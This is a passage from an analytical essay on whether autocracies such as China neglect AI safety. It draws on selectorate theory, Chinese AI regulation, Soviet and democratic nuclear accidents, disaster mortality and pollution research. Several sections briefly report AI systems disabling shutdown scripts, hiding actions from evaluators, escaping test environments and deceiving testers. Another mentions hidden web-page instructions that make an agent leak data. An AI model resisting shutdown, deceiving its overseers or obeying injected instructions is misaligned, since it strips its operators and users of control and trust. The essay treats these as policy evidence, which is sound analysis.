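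The ruler who supplies 50 is in danger, but he can escape by supplying much less or much more. Cutting public goods shrinks the economy and his tax revenue, but it also makes his supporters depend more on private goods. They then have more to lose by deserting him, so he can pay them less. Expanding public goods weakens their loyalty. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's own numerical example, rulers with between 39 and 662 supporters face a credible threat of revolution. Of these, rulers with up to 494 supporters do better to cut public goods, and the rest do better to expand them.

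The choice also depends on where the ruler's money comes from. If he relies on taxes, he needs citizens who are healthy, informed and able to travel, so suppression costs him revenue. If he relies on oil or foreign aid, he loses much less by keeping them poor and isolated. His citizens also have more reason to overthrow him, because a democratic government would spend the oil money on them. By this reasoning, a Gulf monarch can suppress his citizens more than the Chinese leadership can, because it costs him less revenue.

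Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They measured coordination goods with an index of civil liberties, radios per person, general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They treated the threat of revolution as rising if a country had more demonstrations, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions than five years earlier. Where the threat was rising and the coalition was very small, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the index five years later. Among governments with the largest coalitions, the extra revenue or aid was not associated with a significant change.

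The results for calmer countries fit the theory less well. Oil and aid should have had no effect where unrest was falling, because a ruler who faces no revolt has no need to suppress anything. Aid had none, but the estimated effect of oil was at least as large as in the threatened countries. Oil-funded rulers may restrict these freedoms all the time, not only during protests. The study also counts strikes as a sign of both freedom and danger, though Bueno de Mesquita and Smith got similar results when they used civil liberties alone.

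This model, like the original, treats all public goods as a single package. If a good doesn't help people organise, supplying more of it leaves r(g) unchanged and only makes revolt less attractive, so a threatened ruler has no political reason to cut it. Many AI safety measures are like this, although they can calm the public only if people notice and value them.

### Which AI safety measures help opponents?

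| Measure | What the ruler gains | What his opponents gain | Catastrophic risks it reduces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content filtering | Less criticism and fewer rumours | Little | Misuse, if the filter also covers weapons and hacking |
| Model registration | Knowledge of who runs which systems | Little | Misuse and careless release |
| Operator control, such as shutdown switches and human approval | AI that obeys his officials | Little | Loss of control that the operator notices in time |
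| Protection for whistleblowers | Warning of dangers his officials hide | Evidence of corruption and abuse | Dangers that developers or officials conceal |
| Public disclosure of incidents | Fewer repeated accidents | Evidence that the government failed | Failures that other developers could learn to avoid |
| Independent audits | More reliable tests | Expert critics he doesn't control | Faulty or dishonest tests, including those of state systems |
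| Press scrutiny | Information from outside his own bureaucracy | A way to reach the public | Dangers that insiders ignore |

Measures meant to help only the ruler can still reduce serious risks. To keep a chatbot from discussing a banned protest, a company filters its training data, trains it to refuse and tests it with probing questions. The same methods can keep it from explaining how to make a nerve agent. A government that has built this system for political reasons could extend it to block information about weapons fairly cheaply.

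Operator control is even more useful because it directly addresses loss of control. But a shutdown switch works only if someone in charge knows that something is wrong and is willing to press it. Suppose an engineer discovers that a security ministry's AI system has been deceiving its testers. If the minister has staked his career on the system, he may order her to keep quiet, and without legal protection or a free press she has no one else to tell. Operator control also doesn't protect people from the operator, who could use a perfectly obedient AI to make his rule permanent.

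A ruler can get some of the benefits of disclosure without informing the public by ordering companies to report incidents to a ministry and making auditors answer to it. This works well if the ministry is competent and tells him the truth, but its officials may have approved the system that failed, which would give them their own reasons to hide the failure.

### How China's rules treat loss of control

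China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices the internet. Under its guidance, a standards committee called TC260 has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. The frameworks are not binding, but a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) expects regulators to use the latest one as a benchmark.

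Loss of control appeared in the 2024 framework as a distant possibility. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the 2025 edition proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese officials and companies. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and has used earlier work to draft Chinese standards. These facts make the framework better evidence of official thinking than a diplomatic speech would be.

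TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes these dangers as having begun to happen. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, hid their actions from evaluators, and broke out of test environments into real computer systems. It warns that AI is starting to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for work on common norms for catastrophic risks. The Chinese state evidently has more than one view of the danger, since the state security minister's essay, published the day before TC260 released this version on 14 September, left loss of control off its list.

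Regulators have also begun to apply these ideas to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that joint guidelines from May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say users should keep the final decision over what an agent does, which is a direct form of operator control.

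Much of the detailed news about these policies reaches foreigners through *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety research firm Concordia AI. Its spring 2026 issue reports that TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March. The chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and co-authored *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a public assessment of frontier AI risks. One vice-chair comes from a research institute of the police ministry. The newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks, but the proposals include limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI has joined the working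 group, so it knows the process well but is not a detached observer.

### Why political content comes first

The binding rules have different priorities. A company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch the model in China. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, the standards issued in March 2025 require companies to guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity and endangering national security, are at the top of the list. Each company must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

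One of the bodies that drafted the standards helped write sample questions, some of which test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, or Taiwan's democratisation as an attack on national unity. The China Media Project then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek offered none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also promoted official ones. This was a small test, but the sample questions would lead a company to train its model to give such answers.

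Some of the 31 risks match international standards, and a model that refuses to help terrorists makes everyone safer. But a company whose model has passed thousands of political questions may still release a dangerous agent. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, reports that Chinese models are aligning more closely with the Communist Party's ideology, and that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. If both findings are right, developers have put much more effort into controlling what models tell Chinese citizens than into limiting what hackers can make them do.

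Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect it to remain the top priority. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds the same priority a year later. Its contacts at China's main AI conference said developers treat safety largely as a matter of compliance, so companies have limited reason to work on dangers that regulators don't test for. An earlier issue of *AI Safety in China* describes a major state-linked think tank that accepted the possibility of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

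Even in the new framework, preventing loss of control competes with other state interests. TC260 calls promoting innovation the first priority. Its list of safety risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software, which an American safety researcher would probably classify as a trade policy issue.

Timing could explain part of this ranking. Chatbots that contradicted the party were an immediate problem when regulators wrote their first rules, whereas agents that break out of tests are recent. China can also set standards quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards to implement it, and within another nine months some of them were in force. However, those early standards covered the labelling of AI-generated content, which helps people recognise fakes but doesn't stop an AI from escaping control. A regime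 afraid of rumours would want such labels anyway.

The party does not always choose control over growth. It has generally supported open-weight models, although TC260 acknowledges that users can remove their safeguards and that developers can't then fix every copy. A government that cared only about controlling information would be unlikely to allow such models. But open models have helped Chinese AI to spread, and Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would expect an autocrat to avoid restrictions that slow growth too much.

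### Who may look for problems

China has done less to allow scrutiny that opponents could use, though its rules leave some room for outsiders. TC260's 2026 framework lists public oversight alongside government regulation and industry self-discipline. The Straits Times reports that developers may hire outside assessors, and that Chinese standards allow for independent researchers to test open models. But a company has more influence over the result when it chooses and pays its own assessor than when it must admit an inspector. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed.

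State bodies can test AI models for dangers without telling the public which models have them. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI safety benchmark. *AI Safety in China* reports that the academy has usually published results without naming the models, and that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. Officials may learn which company's model deceives its evaluators, but customers and journalists would not find out from the published results. Commercial secrecy could also explain why the models are not named, and tests for deception are still immature.

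New ethics rules follow a similar pattern. Since April 2026, universities, research institutes and companies have had to set up committees that review AI projects before they begin. An institution may have an outside service centre do the review, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. A good committee could stop a reckless experiment, but its members review their own employer's projects, and the rules, as Concordia AI describes them, give the committee no role in informing the public.

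The authorities do publicise AI dangers when it suits them. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, spread rapidly in China. The national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data, and more than 100,000 people forwarded a People's Daily report of the warning. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title drew more than a million views on one social network. The manual warned that the agent could also spread misinformation. These warnings probably made users safer, but officials decided what the public would hear. An engineer who wanted to warn people about one of the ministry's own AI systems would need a newspaper willing to publish without the ministry's permission.

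## What do industrial and nuclear accidents show?

The Soviet Union had two of the worst nuclear accidents in history, at Kyshtym in 1957 and Chernobyl in 1986, and for decades engineers at its nuclear plants had no newspaper that would print a warning. Britain, the United States and Japan, whose leaders needed far more supporters to stay in power, also had serious accidents, at Windscale, Three Mile Island and Fukushima. If small-coalition rulers neglect safety, the Soviet Union should differ from the other three countries in how it treated warnings, what it admitted and what it fixed.

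| Accident | Date | Radioactivity released (petabecquerels) | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union | 29 September 1957 | About 74 beyond the site, all substances | No agreed figure; exposed villagers later had more cancer |
| Windscale, Britain | 10 October 1957 | About 1.8 of iodine-131 | None at the time; perhaps 100 later from cancer |
| Three Mile Island, United States | 28 March 1979 | Less than 0.001 of iodine-131 | None detected |
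| Chernobyl, Soviet Union | 26 April 1986 | About 1,760 of iodine-131 | About 30 within months; up to 4,000 projected among the most exposed |
| Fukushima, Japan | 11 March 2011 | 100 to 500 of iodine-131 | None from acute radiation; more than 2,000 from the evacuation and its aftermath |

A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays a second. Iodine-131 reaches people mainly through milk and collects in the thyroid gland. The figures for Chernobyl and Fukushima come from the UN's scientific committee on radiation. The waste at Kyshtym was too old to contain much iodine, so the total for Kyshtym isn't directly comparable with the others.

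Chernobyl released about three million times as much iodine-131 as Three Mile Island, though fuel melted at both plants. Much of the difference arose because a thick concrete containment building at Three Mile Island held in almost everything, while the Chernobyl reactor had no full containment. Britain's government answered to far more people than the Soviet one did, but its two Windscale reactors, built in a hurry to make plutonium for bombs, had no containment either. Fans blew air through the core and out of a chimney, which had filters only because the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them late in construction.

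### Who knew, and who could have acted

Chernobyl's reactor, a Soviet type called the RBMK, had two flaws that made each other worse. Water in the core slowed the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons, so when the water boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up and boil more water. The emergency rods should have stopped this, but they had graphite sections at their lower ends. A rod dropping from its highest position first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which raised the power there before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, adds that the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

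Soviet specialists had ample warning of the RBMK's flaws. Another RBMK, near Leningrad, partly melted in 1975. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania measured the surge that the rods could cause. The designers told other plants that they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did. According to *The Soviet Union’s pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, at least thirteen serious accidents had already happened at Soviet power reactors, and the state hid them even from the industry's managers and operators. Digges reports in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant* that radio and television did tell people around Leningrad to stay indoors in 1975, but the details of the accident are still classified. The designers and ministries in Moscow could have fixed the RBMK, whereas the night shift at Chernobyl ran its test without knowing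 that the emergency button could make matters worse.

Companies in democracies ignored warnings too. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to alert its other customers. The company had still not done so eighteen months later, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators there made the same mistake. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for further study instead of building a wall, and told the regulator about the figure four days before the 2011 tsunami.

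At Windscale, the staff were heating the core to release energy that had built up in its graphite, but their temperature sensors were not in the hottest places. At Kyshtym, a cooling system failed on a tank of radioactive waste, and so did the instruments that should have revealed the failure. In all five cases, somebody inside the organisation knew of a weakness or could have found it, so coalition size doesn't predict which organisations were careless. But the American and Japanese warnings stayed with a few companies and officials, whereas the Soviet state withheld its whole record of reactor accidents from the people who ran the reactors.

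### What governments admitted

The tank that exploded near Kyshtym held 70 to 80 tons of waste from Mayak, a secret plutonium plant. Fallout reached an area where about 270,000 people lived. Rabl's *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* describes how the regional press speculated about polar lights, and how the state then ordered peasants to slaughter their animals and demolished more than 20 villages without officially explaining why. The authorities moved the three nearest villages within two weeks, but people in most of the others waited between eight months and nearly two years to be moved. Some kept grazing animals on land inside the closed zone, partly because nobody had officially told them it was contaminated.

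The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in the 1970s, American nuclear scientists concluded that his account was probably based on exaggerated rumours of minor incidents. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) reports that Soviet files later showed Medvedev was much closer to the truth. In 1980, a researcher counting nuclear accidents could easily have left out one of the largest.

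A reactor at Windscale caught fire eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion. The British government banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometres, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (2017), so the public knew of the fire and had some protection from it. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full inquiry report secret for thirty years, partly because he feared it would deter the United States from sharing nuclear weapons technology. He published a summary that blamed the staff more than the full report did. Both sites made plutonium for bombs, and military secrecy made both governments less open than they might have been about an accident at a power station.

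Soviet authorities evacuated the town beside Chernobyl 36 hours after the explosion, and told the world only after detectors in Sweden had picked up the fallout. They were far more open four months later, when 28 Soviet specialists presented a report in Vienna. Physics Today's *Soviets assess cause of Chernobyl accident* (1986) calls the report "very frank", though it placed heavy blame on the reactor staff. The delegation conceded that the reactor's design had drawbacks but insisted that only flagrant rule-breaking could have turned them into a disaster. Western nuclear professionals endorsed that emphasis on human error, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 1992, the IAEA's safety advisers admitted that they had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not looked for another, and they gave the reactor's design much more of the blame.

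The Soviet government hid the Kyshtym accident for three decades but published an account of Chernobyl within four months. The leadership's coalition had hardly grown between the two accidents, but Chernobyl's fallout had reached countries with detectors, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted more openness than his predecessors had. Foreign monitoring can evidently force some honesty from a ruler even when the ruler's own citizens can't.

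Japan also withheld information about the Fukushima accident. TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months on its president's instructions, and the government kept quiet for months about a worst-case scenario in which people as far away as Tokyo might have had to leave. But the Japanese parliament set up an independent commission, which in 2012 publicly blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. No Soviet body could have published such a finding about its own leadership in 1957, or probably in 1986.

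### Who paid, and what changed

A Soviet court sentenced Chernobyl's director and two other managers to ten years in a labour camp, but the reactor's designers were not tried. Japanese prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's executives until a citizens' panel forced a trial, and the courts then acquitted them. The owner of Three Mile Island paid fines that were small compared with the cost of the accident. Nobody went on trial over Windscale. On this evidence, autocracies may punish individuals more harshly, but imprisoning operators does not fix design flaws such as those in Chernobyl's control rods.

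The reforms that followed are more informative. Britain permanently shut both Windscale reactors and created a nuclear inspectorate. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission published its findings in seven months, and American utilities founded an institute for plants to share reports of faults. After Fukushima, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Soviet engineers modified the control rods and fuel of the remaining RBMK reactors only after Chernobyl, the country's second major nuclear accident.

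The Soviets could have learned a good deal from Three Mile Island, which the Americans had investigated in public. But the foreword to the IAEA report says the Soviet Union had not acted on that accident's main lessons, including better operator training and the systematic study of past faults. Secrecy about the country's own accidents was therefore only part of the problem.

### Do more people die in disasters under autocrats?

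Five accidents are far too few to estimate accident rates, and all five are famous failures. A fair comparison would include the reactors that ran safely. Industrial statistics cover more cases but are hard to interpret. Dawn's *Chinese companies' political connections can be lethal for employees* (2015) reports that in 2003 China's coal mines killed 30 times as many workers per ton of coal as South Africa's. South Africa was a democracy, but it was also about three times as rich per person and dug much more of its coal from the surface, where mining is safer. Either government could also have missed or hidden some deaths.

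Natural disasters offer a larger sample. Governments can't prevent earthquakes, but they can reduce deaths by enforcing building codes and training rescuers. Matthew Kahn's study *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) covered 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. But Kahn's measures of institutions included inequality, ethnic divisions and the quality of government, so his results don't isolate the effect of how many supporters a ruler needs.

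Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, tested that number directly, using the W scores from *The Logic of Political Survival*, which Smith co-wrote. They asked whether leaders lose office because a disaster happens or because people die in it. They tracked the tenure of 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004.

| Change in a leader's risk of losing office | Smallest coalitions | Largest coalitions |
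| --- | --- | --- |
| Five disasters in a year, no deaths | Up about 20% | Down about 7% |
| Five disasters and 10,000 deaths | About the same as with no deaths | Nearly doubles |

A democratic leader can gain from a disaster by handling it well, but loses much support if thousands die. For an autocrat, the disaster itself is dangerous, because camps and shelters bring angry people together and a damaged state has more trouble watching and punishing them. A disaster can therefore partly substitute for the coordination goods that autocrats withhold. After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the army drove survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries.

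This gives an autocrat a reason to prevent disasters where he can, but very little reason to save lives once one has begun. The finding about deaths may partly reflect bad records, though. If autocrats hide deaths, recorded tolls are inaccurate, and a real link between deaths and losing office would be hard to detect.

The evidence that large coalitions reduce the death toll is weaker than the evidence on tenure. At the sample's average values, which describe a country of about 8 million people with an income of about $1,600 per person, the main estimates predict almost no difference in deaths between the largest and smallest coalitions. In a country of 10 million with an income of $11,000 per person, they predict about a quarter fewer deaths under the largest coalition than under the smallest. Quiroz Flores and Smith interpret this to mean that large coalitions turn wealth into protection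 and small ones do not. But when they compare each country only with itself over time, the effect of institutions on deaths is no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to how little most countries' institutions changed, and they recover their original result with another statistical method.

### Death quotas in China

An autocrat can make officials answer to him for deaths even if they don't answer to voters. In 2004 the Chinese government began giving each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths for the year, which the province divided among its cities. Provinces then began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred officials who exceeded their ceiling from promotion. By mid-2014, 20 of 31 provincial authorities had such a rule.

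In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the deaths each province reported with the ceiling set by its quota. Far fewer provinces were just over the ceiling than just under it, whereas real accidents would leave similar numbers on each side. This suggests that officials had adjusted the count. Deaths also fell more in provinces that extended the incentive to city officials, so the programme may have saved lives too. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman said that anyone designing such incentives should consider the inspector's point of view and expect some manipulation.

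The fall in China's coal-mining deaths is too large for adjusted counts alone to explain. Official deaths fell from almost 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 350 in 2018, while output more than doubled. China also grew richer, closed thousands of small mines and mechanised others, so the quotas can't account for all of the decline. Still, a government with a small coalition chose to reduce these deaths and largely succeeded.

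A second study suggests that politically connected companies can escape the rules. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, examined listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been a vice-mayor of its home city or held a higher post. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at the others. After adjustment for differences such as size and industry, the rate at connected companies was still two to three times as high.

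To test whether dangerous companies were simply keener to hire former officials, Fisman and Wang also compared each company with itself as connected executives came and went. The gap remained. In years without a fatal accident, they found no public reports of major safety violations at connected companies, compared with a rate of just under 5 percent at similar unconnected ones. This protection ended when workers died, and over the next 30 trading days connected companies' share prices fell by as much as 9 percent relative to others. The companies also often lost their connected executives.

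In selectorate theory, the impunity these companies received is a private good, and it harmed their workers. The promotion rules counteracted it, since death rates fell mainly at connected companies after provinces adopted the rules. But provinces chose when to adopt them, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. The gap between connected and unconnected companies was smallest in coal mining, perhaps because deaths at remote mines are easier to hide.

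A similar quota for AI would be harder to set because AI incidents are easier to hide. Even if an official keeps a miner's death out of the statistics, his family and coworkers know he died. When an AI model deceives its testers, the only evidence may be a log file, which the company can delete.

### Does China's record predict careless AI development?

Drexel and Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, an article for Foreign Affairs, argue that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. They worked at CNAS, the security think tank. Their argument has three parts:

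- China censors news of disasters, so the public forgets them and companies face little pressure to improve. Nearly four in five Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.
- China is trying to overtake the United States, and a challenger usually accepts more risk than a leader does.
- Officials who report bad news endanger their careers, so they hide small problems until these become large ones. China covered up the SARS outbreak for about four months. It then spent $850 million on a health system meant to prevent another cover-up, and in early 2020 still took weeks to acknowledge that COVID-19 spread between people.

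The third part has the best support, since Kyshtym, the hidden reactor accidents and the adjusted death counts all follow the same pattern. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said China was a hotbed for AI catastrophe much as the Soviet Union was for nuclear catastrophe. SARS and COVID-19 are especially strong evidence, because local officials still had reasons not to use the early warning system that the leadership had paid for.

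The claim about forgetting is weaker. Drexel and Kelley say the 2011 collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou, which killed 40 people, had limited effects on safety. Yet the government cut train speeds after the crash and broke up the railway ministry two years later. The network has since grown several times over without a comparable collision. China's mines also became much safer under the same censorship. China runs more than 50 power reactors and has had no known accident like those in the table. The government could have hidden a small release of radiation, but probably not a large one, because Sweden detected the one from Chernobyl from more than a thousand kilometres away.

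A ruler who doesn't need votes can largely ignore public optimism about AI, so that optimism also explains less than it may seem to. Chinese experts matter more, and their views have changed since the article appeared. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found a significant shift over two years in how China's AI community discussed safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe how some leading Chinese AI figures later built an AI safety institute of their own. Drexel and Kelley expected Chinese AI rules mainly to keep companies obedient and competitive. That fits the binding rules on political content better than the newer standards on loss of control.

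The democratic cases count against a simple contrast between democracies and autocracies. TEPCO's managers put off building a seawall even though the company was not trying to catch up with a rival and had no censors to protect it. Drexel and Kelley also warn that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in developing new AI. The accidents support a narrower claim than theirs, that a Chinese laboratory would be less likely than one in a democracy to let other laboratories learn from a serious near miss. The state academy's habit of not naming the models it tests is a mild form of the same secrecy.

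### Accidents that spare the ruler

Soviet leaders risked money, land and reputation on their nuclear plants, but not their lives, since Chernobyl is about 700 kilometres from Moscow and Kyshtym about twice as far. Chinese leaders likewise don't face the dangers of coal mining. These leaders' neglect of other people's safety therefore doesn't show how much they would have spent on their own.

Some evidence suggests that rulers take more care when a hazard is close to them. *Protecting People from Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores, 2018) compared how many sea-level monitoring stations countries had installed. Countries with large coalitions had more stations, but so did countries with capitals near the coast, whatever their political system. This fits the idea of safety as a survival good, but it doesn't show whether rulers were protecting themselves or the supporters who live around them.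 Rulers also give up much less by installing a monitoring station than by delaying AI development.

Leaders can neglect a danger even when they are exposed to it themselves, as Japan's leaders did before the Fukushima accident. The plant was about 230 kilometres from Tokyo, and in the worst case they might have had to abandon the capital. That danger had existed since the reactors opened, but they had done little about it because they didn't believe such an accident would happen. A ruler who thinks loss of control over AI is equally unlikely could make the same mistake, whether his coalition is small or large.

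The cases apply most directly to what information reaches a ruler. Even a ruler who would spend anything to survive depends on engineers and officials to report problems, and the RBMK's designers, China's local health officials and TEPCO's managers all had reasons to keep quiet. Countries with a free press and independent inquiries have usually uncovered such failures only after an accident. A catastrophe that killed the ruler would leave nobody to hold an inquiry, so he would have to learn from smaller failures beforehand, as the Soviet leadership could have learned from the 1975 accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant.

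## What does environmental protection show, from local pollution to treaties?

Pollution offers a much larger sample than nuclear accidents, because every country pollutes and researchers have compared well over a hundred countries. Pollutants also differ widely in how far their harm spreads. Factory smoke hurts people nearby, who notice it at once. Sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, damages lungs in the city that releases it but can also drift abroad and fall as acid rain. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet for generations, so a country that cuts its emissions receives only a small part of the benefit.

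Leaders with large coalitions might do much better than others at reducing smoke but no better at reducing carbon dioxide, because cutting carbon dioxide mostly protects foreigners and people not yet born. AI safety would also mostly protect such people. However, nearly all the studies measure democracy instead of coalition size, so they test selectorate theory only indirectly.

### Air in cities

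Bernauer and Koubi (2009), in *Effects of political institutions on air quality*, studied sulphur dioxide levels in 107 cities in 42 countries between 1971 and 1996. More democratic countries had cleaner air. Among democracies, those with presidents had cleaner air than those with parliamentary governments. This fits selectorate theory, because presidents tend to need the support of more voters than prime ministers do, but the two kinds of democracy also differ in many other ways. Who the voters were mattered too, since air was dirtier where labour unions were strong and cleaner where green parties were. Union members may fear for their jobs in polluting industries, so a leader who depends on millions of them has a reason to tolerate pollution.

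Cao and Ward (2015), in *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, tested selectorate theory on air pollution and found little support for its simple form. They argue that a large coalition gives a leader a reason to clean the air, but not the means or the time. A clean-air law works only if inspectors visit factories and courts fine the owners, so the government needs *state capacity*, the ability to plan, pass and enforce such laws. It must also expect to stay in power long enough, because refitting power stations takes years.

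Cao and Ward's modified theory therefore predicts cleaner air only where a large coalition, a capable state and a durable regime occur together. As predicted, countries with all three, which they call core democracies, controlled air pollution better than autocracies did. This keeps part of selectorate theory but weakens it as a general rule, since a large coalition alone no longer predicts much. Core democracies also tend to be rich and to have had a free press for decades, and either could help explain their cleaner air.

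The conditions are less of an obstacle for AI because the United States and China, which build most advanced systems, both have capable states and long-lived regimes. If Cao and Ward are right, coalition size should make more difference between two such countries than between, say, two poor countries with few inspectors.

### More capable autocracies pollute more

State capacity doesn't seem to help the environment in autocracies. In *State Capacity and the Environmental Investment Gap in Authoritarian States* (Ward, Cao and Mukherjee, 2014), a ruler wants to keep as much money as he can over his time in office. He can invest in infrastructure such as roads and power stations (I), in environmental protection (E) and in state capacity (C), which helps him collect taxes. These determine the revenue he can extract later:

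Y = A × I^α × E^β × C^γ

Here α, β and γ measure how strongly each investment raises his revenue, and A is a constant. Environmental protection earns him something because healthy workers and clean water help the economy. He does best when another dollar would earn the same in all three uses, which means that

I/E = (α/p_I) / (β/p_E)

where p_I and p_E are the prices of infrastructure and protection.

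Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.1, γ is 0.5 and every price is 1. A ruler with 100 to divide puts 40 into infrastructure, 10 into environmental protection and 50 into state capacity. If a more capable state gives him 200 to divide, he puts 80 into infrastructure and 20 into protection. Spending on protection doubles, but so does the gap between the two, from 30 to 60. Ward and colleagues call this the *environmental investment gap* and assume that pollution grows with it. Their conclusion depends on that assumption. The ruler spends four times as much on infrastructure as on protection in both cases, so if pollution depended on that ratio instead, greater capacity wouldn't increase pollution.

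The data support their prediction, whatever the mechanism. They cover the 39 to 46 authoritarian states with enough information, from 1980 to 2003. Ward and colleagues measured capacity by how much tax a state collected, both as a share of GDP and compared with states that had similar economies. On the second measure, a rise of one standard deviation was associated with about 7 percent more sulphur dioxide per person. More capable autocracies also produced more carbon dioxide and more organic water pollution, such as sewage. Five of the six results remained statistically significant when they compared each country with itself over time.

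The link between state capacity and pollution faded as countries became more democratic. On a democracy scale from −10 to 10, the link was no longer significant above about −3 for sulphur dioxide and about 3 for carbon dioxide and water pollution. Governments of capable states apparently achieve more of what they want, and autocrats have mostly wanted growth.

Single-party regimes emitted about twice as much sulphur dioxide per person as military regimes, after adjustment for income, industry and a communist past. Ward and colleagues suggest that single parties have more key supporters to reward, which leaves less for the environment, whereas selectorate theory expects more supporters to mean more public goods. But they are counting party members, of whom China had 77.9 million in 2009. Most of them belong to the selectorate and not to the winning coalition, so the result contradicts the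 theory less directly than it seems to.

The model also suggests that rising spending on AI safety can be misread as a sign that risk is falling. With a larger budget, a ruler who earns more from data centres than from safety tests would spend more on both, but the gap between the two amounts would widen. The danger could therefore grow even if his safety budget doubled every year.

### Signing treaties and cutting emissions

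Governments can promise to protect the environment without doing it. Researchers therefore distinguish *commitment*, such as signing treaties and filing reports, from *outcomes*, such as how much gas a country releases.

*Political Institutions and Pollution Control* (Congleton 1992), one of the earliest studies, argues that political institutions largely determine environmental regulation and that a country's natural resources matter less. An autocrat who fears losing office soon will care less about later damage. He also takes a larger share of national income than any voter, so he loses more when regulation slows the economy, although his wealth may make him value clean air more. The large share that gave Olson's settled bandit a reason to protect the economy can therefore also give an autocrat a reason to resist regulation.

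Congleton found that democracies were more likely to sign the 1985 and 1987 agreements to protect the ozone layer. They also emitted more methane and more of the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone. Neumayer (2002), in *Do democracies exhibit stronger international environmental commitment?*, questions the result on signing because 19 of the 28 countries that had signed or joined the 1985 agreement by 1988 were rich democracies, which had caused most of the damage. Most developing countries were waiting to see what rich ones would offer them, and nearly every country eventually joined.

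Neumayer therefore chose four agreements that many countries had not joined around 2000. They covered greenhouse gases (the Kyoto Protocol), ozone, trade in hazardous chemicals, and genetically modified organisms. Democracies were more likely to have signed or ratified them. Democracies also belonged to more environmental organisations, protected more of their land and filed more of the reports required by the treaty on trade in endangered species. These results held for four measures of democracy and when Neumayer left out the rich countries. The reports and protected land are stronger evidence than the signatures, because signing requires little of a government. The United States, for example, signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it.

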